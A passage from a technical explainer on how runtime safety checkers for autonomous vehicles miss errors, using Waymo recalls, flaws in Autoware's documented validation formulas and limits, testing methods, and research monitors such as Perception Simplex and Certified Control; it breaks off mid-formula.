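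Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently detected the bus, since they began to stop, but it is harder to tell from the outside whether they later lost track of the lights or applied the wrong rule. A checker could enforce the simple rule that a car stopped for a school bus must stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in, but only as long as the perception system kept detecting the lights and the arm correctly.

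### Waymo: closed freeway lanes

In the spring of 2026, Waymo cars entered closed parts of freeways 13 times, according to the company's June recall filing. Six of these entries were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones separating a closed lane from an open one. Waymo did not report how long each car stayed in the closed area.

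A path into a closed lane can pass every kind of trajectory check described earlier. Moving 3.5 m sideways over 3 s takes a peak sideways acceleration of about 2.4 m/s², far below the 9.8 m/s² limit in Autoware's example. The map still shows the lane as open unless someone has marked it as closed. A collision check treats a row of cones as separate small obstacles, so a path between them can pass if the gap is wide enough for the car. An empty lane may even score better than a busy one because it leaves more distance to other vehicles.

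The checker has no information that the lane is closed. The closure also undermines the assumptions behind other rules. For instance, the Munich researchers' checker normally assumes that pedestrians will not step in front of a passing car, but workers in a closed lane have good reason to expect no passing cars. With the RSS parameters used earlier, a car doing 29 m/s (65 mph) needs about 127 m to stop, so it could easily reach a worker who stepped out from behind a parked lorry.

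Waymo said that in the May events its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If the software did not recognise the zone, it was working with a false value, that the lane was open. If it recognised the cones but ranked another hazard above them, the value was correct and the error was in the ranking. Such a ranking, like the rulebooks described earlier, lets one rule override another. Waymo did not say how many of the seven events had each cause.

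The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles that had the fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a driver. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures, since these are known before any car arrives. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

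The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that eight closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Unless a later release had undone the June changes, these cars already had the remedy, which may have prevented other incursions but had not removed the cause.

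In another incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing all traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Software that does not recognise this manoeuvre would treat the police as slow vehicles with free space beside them. A rule against using the shoulder would have blocked the attempt. Waymo may have had no such rule, or its rule may have allowed exceptions for passing obstacles.

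California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo issued a recall within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). It announced a second recall at the same time, for cars that mishandled intersections where a person was directing traffic (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Some did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to.

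Reports differ on the size of the November recalls. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each, covering the fifth- and sixth-generation systems and apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that number probably comes from the June filing, which has the same figure. Waymo had fixed the problem with hand signals before it filed the recall. It still had no final remedy for the problem with closed lanes on 30 November and was keeping its cars off freeways nationwide in the meantime.

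### False values, bad rules and missing rules

Several of these cases have more than one cause. The entries for missing rules are the least certain, because a company may have had a rule that it did not publish.

| Case | False value | Bad rule | Situation apparently without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | The pedestrian's predicted path | Delayed and limited braking | Crossing away from a crosswalk |
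| Cruise, March 2023 | The motion of the bus | | |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Side impact; not yet in the kerb lane | | A person under the car |
| Waymo, 2024 | The pickup's motion; the pole's damage score | | |
| Waymo, flooded lanes | | Slowing without having to stop | |
| Waymo, spring 2026 | The lane is open | Other hazards ranked too high | |
| Waymo, autumn 2026 | Probably that the lane is open | | Police slowing all traffic |

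A bad rule is the easiest of these to correct once someone has found it. Uber knew exactly what its braking rules did, so it could change them and simulate the result. In its simulation of the Tempe crash, the later software classed the pedestrian correctly from 88 m away and started braking more than 4 s before the original impact. But part of this improvement came from keeping an object's tracking history when its class changed. With the old predictions, the new rules could have started braking only 1.2 s before impact.

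## How mistakes in the rules stay hidden

A wrong value can also pass because a mistake in the rule makes the checker accept values that the engineers meant to reject. Such a mistake can last for years, because the checker keeps returning "valid", just as it would with a correct rule when nothing is wrong. Engineers soon notice a rule that is too strict, because it causes false alarms.

Suppose a planner outputs ten trajectories a second and one in a million is dangerous, or about one every 28 hours. An eight-hour test then has a 75% chance of including no dangerous trajectories, in which case a correct rule would reject nothing and its log would look the same as that of a broken rule that accepts everything.

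### A formula with a missing term

Autoware is a good example because its developers publish the formulas, limits and default settings of their checks, which few companies do. One check limits lateral jerk, which is high when a car swerves suddenly.

The right formula follows from the car's acceleration, which has a forward part $a$ and a sideways part $v^2\kappa$, where $v$ is the speed and $\kappa$ the curvature of the path. Let $s$ be the distance along the path. The sideways part changes at the rate

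$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(v^2\kappa\right) = v^3\,\frac{d\kappa}{ds} + 2\,v\,a\,\kappa$$

The car is also turning, at a rate of $v\kappa$ radians per second, and its forward acceleration turns with it. This adds another $v a \kappa$ to the sideways jerk, so the total is

$$j_{\text{lat}} = v^3\,\frac{d\kappa}{ds} + 3\,v\,a\,\kappa$$

The formula in Autoware's documentation has $v^2$ instead of $v$ in the second term. The documentation adds that the implementation leaves out the first term as a simplification, so the documented check is

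$$j_{\text{doc}} = 3\,v^2 a\,\kappa$$

The units reveal the extra power of $v$. Jerk is in m/s³, but $v^2 a \kappa$ comes out in m²/s⁴. The missing term doesn't affect the units, so only a worked example reveals it. Take a car at 15 m/s and a bend with a radius of 50 m, which has a curvature of 0.02 per metre:

| Manoeuvre at 15 m/s | Right formula | Documented check | Result with the default limit of 7.0 m/s³ |
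|---|---|---|---|
| Steering into the bend over 5 m at constant speed | 13.5 m/s³ | 0 | Miss |
| Accelerating at 1 m/s² in the middle of the bend | 0.9 m/s³ | 13.5 | False alarm |

In the first row, the curvature rises by 0.004 per metre for each metre travelled, so the lateral jerk is $15^3 \times 0.004 = 13.5$ m/s³. The sideways acceleration goes from zero to 4.5 m/s² in a third of a second, which gives the same figure. The documented check computes zero because $a$ is zero, and it would do so for any steering at constant speed. Criticality Metrics lists rapid steering as the situation where lateral jerk matters, so the check fails in the situation where it is most needed. The default limit is also about 40% higher than the United Nations figure of 4.9 m/s³ in that catalogue.

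The program may not contain both mistakes. If it used $v^2$, it would raise false alarms on every winding road and someone would probably have noticed, so that mistake may exist only in the documentation. The code is more likely to omit the first term, because Autoware describes the omission as a property of the implementation. Autoware's earlier documentation, from before the checks became separate modules, describes the same simplification. Correcting $v^2$ without adding the first term would remove the false alarm in the table but not the miss.

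Another program may catch what this check misses. According to Autoware's *Control Validator*, a separate check on the control software calculates lateral jerk from the speed and the steering rate, assuming constant speed. For a car with a distance $L$ between its axles whose front wheels turn at a rate $\dot\delta$, this is approximately

$$j \approx \frac{v^2\,\dot\delta}{L}$$

which is the first term of the right formula in another form. For the bend in the table and an $L$ of 2.8 m, it gives 13.5 m/s³, above that check's limit of 10. But this check runs after the plan has passed the planning validator. It also only publishes a status and diagnostic messages, so some other program has to act on them.

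### Limits that nothing can exceed

A correct formula is no use if its limit is too high. These are some of Autoware's default limits for planned trajectories:

| What the check limits | Default limit | What the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between planned and actual speed | 100 m/s | A plan that starts at 119 m/s when the car is doing 20 m/s |
| Sideways distance from the car to the path | 100 m | A path about 28 lanes away |
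| Distance between neighbouring points | 100 m | 1,000 m/s, if the points are 0.1 s apart |
| Curvature | 2 per metre | A turn with a radius of 0.5 m |
| Steering rate | 10 rad/s | Front wheels that turn 57° in 0.1 s |

All these checks are on by default. The speed check runs on every trajectory, but it returns "valid" for any speed a road car can reach.

A loose limit can also let through a plan that a wrong formula misses. In the earlier example, a car at 15 m/s plans to switch from a left turn to an equally sharp right turn in 0.1 s. The front wheels would have to turn at 1.1 rad/s, well within the default steering-rate limit of 10 rad/s. The sideways acceleration would change by 9 m/s², a jerk of 90 m/s³, but the documented jerk check computes zero. To be as strict at this speed as a correctly computed jerk check with a limit of 7.0 m/s³, the steering-rate limit would have to be about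 0.09 rad/s, less than a hundredth of the default.

One check can sometimes catch an error that another misses. If the planner suddenly produces a path 50 m to the side, the distance check accepts it, but a separate check detects that the path has moved more than 0.5 m since the previous plan. If the path stays the same and the car slides away from it, that second check misses the problem because it compares plans with each other. The control validator might then detect it, since it allows only 1 m between the planned path and the one it predicts the car will follow.

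Autoware's developers may have set some of these limits high on purpose, so that the checks don't interfere until a user tunes them. Autoware describes itself as a platform for others to extend and lists guaranteeing absolute safety among its non-goals. Its newer safety gate also has much tighter limits, 0.3 rad/s for the steering rate and 0.8 radians for the steering angle, according to Autoware's description of the gate. A company could adopt the defaults, see that the checks are on and return "valid", and wrongly assume that someone chose the limits for a car like its own.

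Even a developer who tunes a limit can fail to notice that the change had no effect. The current documentation uses the name "acceleration.threshold" for the limits on sideways acceleration, speeding up and braking. Their defaults are 9.8, 9.8 and −9.8 m/s², so they can't all be the same setting. The earlier documentation had three separate names. If a developer lowers "acceleration.threshold" to 4 and the program expects another name, it may ignore the new value and keep using 9.8.

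### What Autoware does with an invalid trajectory

Even when a check finds a problem, the car may still follow the plan. By default, Autoware's planning validator publishes an invalid trajectory to the control software "as it is", and it blocks the trajectory only if a developer changes this setting. The validator also sends a diagnostic message so that another part of the system can respond, for example by starting an emergency stop.

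The check for sudden sideways jumps is an exception. Its own setting, action code 2, overrides the default, but the documentation defines the codes in two ways:

| Code | In the introduction | In the table of settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Publish the trajectory as it is | Publish the invalid trajectory as it is |
| 1 | Stop publishing | Publish the last valid trajectory |
| 2 | Publish the last valid trajectory | Publish the last valid trajectory with a soft stop |

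In the earlier version, the introduction and the table both described the codes as the introduction does now. The developers probably changed the codes later and updated only the table. Someone who chooses code 1 to cut off a faulty planner could instead leave the car driving on an old plan.

The two meanings of code 2 also lead to different driving. Under one, the car keeps following its last valid plan at the planned speed, while under the other it brakes at up to 1 m/s², with the braking increasing at only 0.3 m/s³. Stopping this gently from 20 m/s takes more than 20 s and over 230 m. A 10-second plan at that speed covers only 200 m, so it would run out before the car had stopped. The plan would still pass the check on trajectory length, which assumes braking at 5 m/s² and therefore a stopping distance of 40 m.

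Another setting controls how many invalid trajectories can occur in a row without turning the diagnostic message into an error. The default is 0, so the first invalid trajectory causes an error. If a developer raises the setting to 1 to suppress brief false alarms, it takes two in a row. A planner that alternated between valid and invalid trajectories would then never cause an error, even though half its trajectories were invalid.

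### Units, coordinates and old data

A unit error can stay hidden because the program compares numbers without checking their units. The configuration file for Autoware's safety gate sets a maximum speed of 16.7 m/s, which is 60 km/h. If a developer entered 60, assuming the unit was km/h, the gate would accept speeds up to 216 km/h. The file gives the unit in a comment, which the program ignores. The opposite mistake, comparing a speed in km/h with a limit of 16.7, would make the gate reject anything above running pace, so developers would notice it on the first drive.

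Documentation can introduce such mistakes. Autoware's description of the control validator lists metres as the unit for both an assumed acceleration of 5.0 and an assumed delay of 0.2. It also describes an acceleration setting named "offset" as a ratio and one named "scale" as an acceleration, which looks like a swap. Anyone who trusts these descriptions would adjust the wrong setting.

Mistakes about coordinates work in a similar way. Suppose a rule looks for objects less than 2 m to either side of the car and up to 40 m ahead, with the car at the origin. If the positions arrive in map coordinates, with the origin at the edge of a city, every object appears to be kilometres away and the rule accepts every plan. A smaller mix-up is harder to notice. If one program measures the gap to the vehicle ahead from the car's rear axle and another expects it from the front bumper, a gap of 38 m can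 appear as nearly 42 m, which is enough to pass the 40.4 m that RSS required in the earlier example.

Even a correct rule can fail when its input data is old. Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m apart, when the perception software freezes and the checker keeps receiving the same object list. The vehicle ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 25 m. The checker tests each new plan against the frozen list, which still shows a 45 m gap, and accepts about 35 plans before the car hits the stationary vehicle 3.5 s after the braking began.

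A limit on the age of the data keeps a rule from using outdated input if the time stamps are right. Autoware's earlier documentation allows a trajectory to be up to 1 s old, which is 20 m of travel at 20 m/s. The current validator discards traffic-light data older than 0.5 s. Engineers also need to decide what a rule does once it has discarded its input. If a red-light rule accepts any plan when it has no traffic-light data, a failed camera disables the rule. The age limit also fails if a program copies an old object list and stamps the copy with the current time, because the old data then looks new.

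### Rules that never switch on

Many rules apply only under a condition. Autoware checks whether the planned path points in roughly the same direction as the car, but only if the path's direction near the car has changed by more than 0.1 radians since the previous plan. The developers added this condition because the planner is not generally responsible for keeping the two directions close. But if the path turns by 0.09 radians with each plan, it will be more than 90° from its original direction after 18 plans, and the check will never have run. The check also doesn't run if the car spins while the path stays still.

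The validator also suppresses its errors while a person is driving and writes only debugging logs. This is sensible because the plan has no effect then, but it means a clean error log from manual drives is no evidence that the rules are right. If a fault made the software treat automated driving as manual, the validator would suppress errors while the plan was controlling the vehicle.

Autoware's safety gate has a more basic version of the problem. Its checks are plugins, and the documented default list of plugins is empty. With an empty list, any trajectory counts as having passed every plugin, just as an empty object list satisfies every rule about objects. Autoware 2.0.0 does not launch the gate, so this default does no harm in the standard version, but it could mislead a developer who launches the gate and expects it to work straight away.

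The code also no longer matches its earlier description. Takagi deleted the gate's time-to-collision check in *chore(trajectory_validator): remove a trajectory_validator plugin*, a change to Autoware's code. The configuration file lists the remaining checks as "shadow mode" filters, which suggests that they record their results without removing any trajectories. The file sets the lane check to look 2 s ahead, but the instructions next to it give a default of 3 s, so a car's setting may depend on whether its software loads the file.

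openpilot handles an unfinished setup more safely. The panda, the device between openpilot and the car's internal network, starts in a silent mode and sends nothing until someone selects a safety mode, according to *opendbc*, the code library that holds comma.ai's safety rules. The release version also disables a mode named for allowing all output. If a developer forgets to select a mode, openpilot can't steer, and the mistake is obvious. An empty list of filters has the opposite effect, because the car drives normally.

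A contract can also stop applying without anyone noticing. As the example of Alice's perception showed, a component satisfies its contract whenever the contract's assumption is false. Suppose a checker guarantees that every plan it accepts stays in the lane, assuming that the car's estimated position is within 0.2 m of the true one. In a long tunnel without satellite signals, the error grows to 1 m, and the car could cross the lane line without breaking the contract. A log that records only broken contracts would show no problem in the tunnel. The log should therefore also record how long each contract did not apply.

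### Comparisons with an invalid number

Autoware rejects any trajectory that contains a NaN ("not a number"), but a rule can also create one from valid inputs. A common way to calculate the curvature of a path uses three of its points:

$$\kappa = \frac{4A}{d_1 d_2 d_3}$$

Here $A$ is the area of the triangle formed by the three points, and $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are its side lengths. If two of the points coincide, as they might when the car is stationary, the area and one side length are zero. The computer then divides zero by zero and gets NaN, although every number in the trajectory was valid.

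The result depends on how the programmer wrote the rule. Both of these look right for a limit of 1 per metre:

- Reject the trajectory if $\kappa > 1$.
- Accept the trajectory only if $\kappa \leq 1$.

A rule can reject a trajectory if a value is over its limit, or accept the trajectory only if the value is within the limit. These two versions always agree for ordinary numbers. If the value is NaN ("not a number"), both comparisons are false, so the first version accepts the trajectory and the second rejects it. The second version may raise a false alarm when the value is NaN only because the trajectory's points are too close together, but an engineer will hear about it.

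TIER IV's *Planning Error Monitor* lists limits of an older Autoware checker, which calculates a trajectory's curvature at a point from the points 1 m behind and 1 m ahead of it. The result may be wrong if the points are too close together, and the checker can't calculate curvature at either end of the trajectory. Other checks have to cover the start, where the car is about to drive.

### Feeding the checker bad trajectories

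The most direct way to find these mistakes is to give the checker something it should reject. TIER IV provides a tool that does this while the planner is running. It takes a trajectory, inserts an invalid point and publishes the result under the original name, so the checker receives it as if it came from the planner. If the checker raises no error, either the rule is broken or something has disconnected it.

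Testing a rule in the running system can reveal mistakes that testing its code alone would miss, such as an empty list of filters, a misspelled setting or an input in the wrong coordinates. The test should also cover what happens after the check, because with Autoware's default action, the control software would still receive a trajectory that the checker had correctly marked as invalid.

The TIER IV tool stops reading input after its first trajectory to avoid reading its own output, so it produces only one pattern of error. One large error won't reveal a limit that is slightly too loose. A better test uses one value just below the limit and one just above it. For the jerk rule, a car at a constant 15 m/s reaches the limit of 7.0 m/s³ when the curvature changes by about 0.0021 per metre for each metre travelled. A trajectory with a rate of 0.0020 should pass and one with a rate of 0.0022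 should fail. The documented check would accept both, which would reveal the missing term.

The tester has to work out the expected results independently. If they copied Autoware's documented formula into the test, the expected result would be zero for both trajectories, the checker would also compute zero, and the test would pass. Injection also can't find mistakes in situations that nobody thought to inject.

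### Testing the tests

Developers can measure how good their tests are by deliberately putting mistakes in the rule. In mutation testing, a program makes one small change to the rule, such as replacing ">" with "<" or 9.8 with 15, then runs the tests again. If the tests still pass, they would miss the same mistake if a developer made it. Suppose the tests for a limit of 9.8 m/s² on sideways acceleration use one trajectory at 5 m/s² and one at 20 m/s². They would pass even with the limit changed to 15. Adding trajectories at 9.7 and 9.9 m/s² would catch the change.

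Mutation testing treats the existing rule as correct, so it can't show that 9.8 was the right limit. It also can't remove a term that the programmer never wrote, so if Autoware's jerk check lacks its first term, every mutated version of the code will lack it too.

comma.ai applies some of these ideas to openpilot's safety code. According to *opendbc*, it runs unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual pieces of code, for each supported variant of a car. It enforces 100% line coverage, which means that the tests must run every line of the safety code at least once. It also uses a mutation test, but this one tests whether its tools notice violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of coding rules for the C language. The limits on steering are outside the scope of that test.

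Full coverage is a demanding standard, and it does catch some mistakes. A line that no test has ever run might crash the program or always return the wrong answer. But running a line is not the same as showing that its numbers are right. Consider a rule with two lines:

1. If the steering torque is above the limit, block the command.
2. Otherwise, send it.

Suppose a rule's limit should be 3 newton-metres but someone typed 30. Tests that read the limit from the program and try values just above and below it will use 31 and 29. Both tests will pass, with 100% coverage. Tests with fixed values of 2 and 4 would catch the mistake, because the rule would let 4 through.

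Software tests confirm only that the program uses the limits its developers intended. openpilot's limits are meant to give an attentive driver time to react, but whether they do depends on people and cars, so checking that requires driving tests. Code coverage also can't reveal missing rules, since it counts only lines that exist.

### Checking that a rule can fire

Before testing a rule on the road, engineers can ask whether any realistic input would make it reject. For a set $X$ of physically possible inputs and a rule $R$ that returns "reject" or "accept", the condition is

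$$\exists x \in X:\ R(x) = \text{reject}$$

Autoware's speed check can never detect a violation if the planned and actual speeds are both between 0 and 70 m/s, because they can then differ by at most 70 m/s and the limit is 100. A program called a solver can automatically search for an input that violates a rule, and for simple rules it can prove that none exists. A solver can also check whether a contract's assumption can ever be true, or whether a rule's starting condition contradicts the rest of the rule.

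Checking whether each rule can fire finds those that never can, with little effort, but a rule that can fire may still fire at the wrong times. The documented jerk check would pass this test because accelerating in a bend makes it reject. A solver that treats values as ordinary real numbers will also overlook NaN, which is not a real number.

### Counting rejections and recording values

Once the cars are driving, developers can compare how often each rule fires with how often it should, using the same calculation as for miles driven without a crash. The rule at the start of this section should reject one dangerous trajectory every 28 hours, so if it works, the chance that it rejects none falls to 5% after about 83 hours. If it has not fired by then, either the planner is better than expected or the rule is broken, and developers can find out which by injecting a dangerous trajectory. Counting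 rejections works only for rules that fire fairly often, because the same test would take 30,000 hours for a danger that arises once in 10,000 hours. A software change can also lower the count, either by fixing the planner or by breaking the rule.

Recording the value that a rule calculated along with its verdict is more informative than recording the verdict alone. If the largest difference between planned and actual speed over a month is 2 m/s, a limit of 100 m/s is too high. If the lateral jerk is exactly zero on a winding road, the formula must be wrong. Engineers would learn this from the first drive, without waiting for a dangerous trajectory. They can also compare two independent calculations on the same recording. For the bend in the earlier table, Autoware's documented planning check would give zero and its control check 13.5 m/s³, so engineers could tell that at least one is wrong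 without knowing the right answer.

Recorded values are less useful for finding a mistake that gives believable results. If a mix-up between axle and bumper makes every gap 4 m too long, the gaps still look normal, and engineers will notice the error only if they compare them with a separate measurement.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A stricter remedy is to prove that a rule does what it should. Manas and colleagues describe work by Rizaldi and others, who wrote several traffic rules in Isabelle/HOL and verified some of them, including one on keeping a safe distance. Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of the proofs people write in it.

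A proof like this could find mistakes that tests miss, because it covers every possible value. To prove Autoware's jerk formula, an engineer would define lateral jerk from the car's motion and try to show that the formula equals it. The proof would fail at the missing term, unless the engineer assumed that the curvature never changes. A simpler tool, which attaches a unit to every number and rejects any sum of m/s³ and m²/s⁴, would find the extra power of $v$. It would not find the missing term, because the remaining terms can still have the right units.

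The proof applies to the mathematical version of the rule, so the program in the car has to match that version. Developers can generate the program from the proven version or prove the program itself correct, but a configuration file may still supply the wrong limit when the car starts.

According to Manas and colleagues, such proofs rule out specific bad outcomes under given assumptions, so an assumption can also be wrong. In the RSS example with both vehicles at 20 m/s, if an engineer assumes that the car never accelerates during its response time, the minimum gap falls from 40.4 to 35 m. A proof assistant will confirm that 35 m is safe under that assumption, because every step of the proof is correct. But if the car is 36 m behind and accelerates at 2 m/s² just as the vehicle ahead brakes, it will hit that vehicle at about 6 m/s.

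## Giving the checker evidence of its own

Even a proven rule gives the wrong answer if its input is wrong, and most of the checks described so far use the same object list as the planner. To address this, some researchers have given the checker separate evidence, usually raw lidar points, that it can assess with simple geometry. Others have added a second learned program that looks for signs of failure in the first, such as an unfamiliar scene or a contradiction in its output.

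### A simple obstacle detector beside the network

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the Simplex architecture to perception. An ordinary self-driving system (Baidu's Apollo in the tests) drives the car, while a much simpler program searches the lidar data for obstacles. The simpler program does not classify what it finds, because a car can avoid a collision without knowing whether the obstacle is a van or a wall, as long as it knows how far away the obstacle is and which stretch of road it blocks. Only overestimating the distance is dangerous, since underestimating it merely causes unnecessary braking.

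The program uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has its lasers stacked vertically, so each direction produces a column of points that starts on the road near the car and moves outwards. For each pair of neighbouring points in a column, the algorithm calculates the slope

$$\alpha = \arctan\frac{\Delta z}{\Delta x}$$

where $\Delta z$ is the difference in height and $\Delta x$ the horizontal distance between them. On a flat road the slope is 0°. Between two points on the back of a van, one directly above the other, it is 90°. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair to the next, the algorithm assigns that point and all the points above it to an obstacle.

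Because the algorithm involves no training, engineers can calculate what it is certain to detect. Bansal and colleagues used the lidar's height and laser angles to derive the minimum obstacle height that guarantees detection at each distance. For the lidar used in Waymo's public recordings, that height is below 0.5 m at distances up to 75 m. Nobody has managed a comparable calculation for a perception network.

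Whenever new lidar results or a new object list arrive, the checker goes through these steps:

1. It takes each obstacle that the lidar algorithm has found.
2. If the object list already has something in that place, it ignores the obstacle.
3. Otherwise, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car can stop.
4. If they could, it brakes.

This guarantees that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle missing from the list, provided that the car drives no faster than

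$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

where $a$ is the car's braking, $L$ the computing delay and $D$ the distance within which detection is certain, minus a small margin. In the researchers' simulation, $a$ was 7.5 m/s², $L$ was 0.01 s and the limit came out at 17.7 m/s. Working backwards, $D$ must have been about 21 m. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 m, but it had only 32 lasers, and at longer distances the back of a car could fall between them. With braking of 4 m/s², the limit would drop to 13 m/s. The car in the running example, at 20 m/s, would be too fast for the guarantee in either case, although a lidar with more lasers would raise the limit.

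### How well the obstacle detector worked

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object or out of place, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes.

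Many of those 7,565 obstacles are the same vehicle in successive frames, so zero misses is weaker evidence than it would be if the obstacles were independent. In that case, it would put the true miss rate below about 1 in 2,500 with 95% confidence. The researchers also counted only misses on these recordings, not false alarms, and their mathematical analysis omits the algorithm's steps meant to reduce false alarms.

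In a simulator, the researchers placed a vehicle in the car's path and deleted it from the network's output. The 2,400 simulations included comparison runs without this fault. At starting speeds below 17.7 m/s, the car with the checker had the same results as a car that braked from the first moment. Above that speed, it crashed more often. These results support the formula well, at least for one kind of obstacle in clear air.

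Haze and fog are a harder problem. Bansal and colleagues use the rule of thumb that lidar range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. The simulated lidar's range would fall to 10 m and 1 m, lowering the speed limit to about 12 m/s and 3.6 m/s. The car would also need a way to determine its lidar's current range, which they leave to other work.

The second step is the design's main weakness. It tests whether an obstacle is in the list, not whether the list describes it correctly. If the list puts the vehicle ahead in the right place but gives its speed as 20 m/s instead of 12 m/s, the checker ignores the error. It would probably also have missed the error in the Tempe crash, which Bansal and colleagues include among the four fatal crashes that motivated their design. Uber's software had detected the pedestrian but was wrong about where she was going.

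The researchers accept this limit deliberately. In their example, a deer jumps in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the checker brakes. Once the network detects it, the checker releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving or stopping might cause a worse crash and the checker cannot judge whether it would.

### Evidence supplied by the driving software

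Snow is another difficulty for a checker with its own lidar program, since snowflakes reflect laser pulses. *Certified Control* argues that software for filtering out snow would make the checker too complex to verify. A crude threshold on the share of lidar points that are close to the car doesn't solve the problem, because a high threshold may miss a motorcycle and a low one will stop the car in a snowfall.

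The proposed solution resembles Sha's sorting example, in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The complex driving software selects the evidence, and a small monitor checks it. With each proposed action, the software must submit a certificate containing a set of lidar points. The lidar signs its data cryptographically, so the software can leave points out but cannot invent or alter them. For the action "continue straight ahead", the monitor checks three things:

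- **Distance:** every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- **Spread:** the points reach both edges of the lane, and extend from the bottom to the top of the space the car will pass through.
- **Density:** no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set width or height.

A pulse that returns from 70 m away shows that nothing blocked its path over that distance. If enough of these paths lie close together, no object larger than the gaps between them can be in the way. The driving software can leave out points from scattered snowflakes because the remaining points still cover the lane. If it wrongly leaves out the points on a fallen branch, the certificate has too large a gap and the monitor rejects it. A fault in the driving software can therefore cause a false alarm, but it cannot hide an obstacle larger than the permitted gaps.

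The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted the certificate when there was only confetti in front of the car. When they altered the driving software to filter out the cables as well, the monitor rejected the certificate. The researchers proved the monitor correct by hand. It had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produced the certificate. They published no miss or false-alarm rates from real traffic.

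The smaller the permitted gap between lidar points, the smaller the obstacles the proof can rule out. An earlier version of *Certified Control* gives a setting that rules out anything at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, or 90 cm wide at 96 m, which is the stopping distance at 31 m/s. At the longer distance, this would rule out a car but not a motorcycle. The car in the running example may need 65.4 m to stop, and at that distance the same setting would leave gaps of about 60 cm, wide enough to miss many pedestrians. Developers can require more points, but only as many as the lidar provides. A horizontal parking barrier can fall between two rows of points and go undetected.

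The certificate does protect against a wrong speed for the vehicle ahead, because it requires the whole stopping distance to be clear whatever that speed is. The car must therefore keep the same long gap as one that always assumes the worst case. *Certified Control* suggests adding RSS rules to certificates, which would shorten the gap but make the monitor depend on the other vehicle's speed again. The monitor could calculate that speed itself only by comparing several certificates, because each one covers a single moment.

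### Certificates for lane lines

The researchers also designed a certificate for lane lines, which are harder to check because they have no physical effect on the car. The driving software submits a camera image and the curves it identified as the lines. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and about 3.7 m apart, the standard width of a US freeway lane, and that they match bright edges in the image.

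On recordings from cars driven with openpilot, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines. openpilot corrected all of them by itself within a few seconds, but at 20 m/s that is long enough for a car to leave its lane. Each check took about 0.18 s on a laptop, which the researchers considered too slow for a real car. The monitor also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or when cars queuing at a traffic light hid the markings.

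In another failure, recorded on video, a Tesla nearly drove into a concrete barrier, presumably because a band of sunlight along it looked like a lane line. The monitor rejected the lines in an image from the video, but a straighter reflection might have passed. The researchers therefore added lidar points to the certificate to show that the lines lie on the ground. In a test with the model car, they raised one strip of tape on a platform so that it looked like a lane line to the camera, and the monitor rejected it. But the driving software also calculates where the ground is, and nothing checks that calculation.

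### What geometry leaves out

Lidar points show that something is there, but not what it is. *Certified Control* gives the example of a paper bag and a falling rock, which can leave the same hole in a certificate. The two lidar designs would handle the following cases differently:

| Situation | Separate obstacle detector | Lidar certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A stopped van is missing from the object list | Brakes | Rejects the plan |
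| The vehicle ahead does 12 m/s but the list gives 20 | Accepts | Rejects the plan unless the full stopping distance is clear |
| The network has correctly ignored a large paper bag | Brakes unnecessarily | Rejects the plan unnecessarily |
| The lane is empty because it is closed | Accepts | Accepts |

The last row describes the problem behind Waymo's freeway recalls. More lidar points would not help, because the lane really is clear. The radar method for checking a vehicle's heading would not help either, because a closed lane contains no vehicle to measure.

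Waymo gives another example, in which a vehicle ahead is on fire but there is enough free road to drive past it. Waymo uses a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, to recognise that the car should turn around or take another route. A fixed rule could cover burning vehicles if someone thought of it in advance, but it would still need a network to recognise the fire. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow to control the car in real time, so a faster system handles the immediate driving.

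### Monitors that look for unfamiliar scenes

A learned monitor uses examples to estimate whether the driving software is likely to fail, so it does not need a rule for each hazard. In *REDOUBT*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues built such a monitor for learned planners and tested it with four planners on nuPlan.

One part of their monitor estimates how familiar a scene is. The planner first turns each scene into a long list of numbers, and a model trained on common scenes estimates how probable that list is. The other part predicts whether the planned trajectory will cause a collision or leave the road. The training data had no labels for such failures, so Wang and colleagues used a penalty based on distance:

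$$\varphi(d) = \max\left(0,\ e^{R-d} - 1\right)$$

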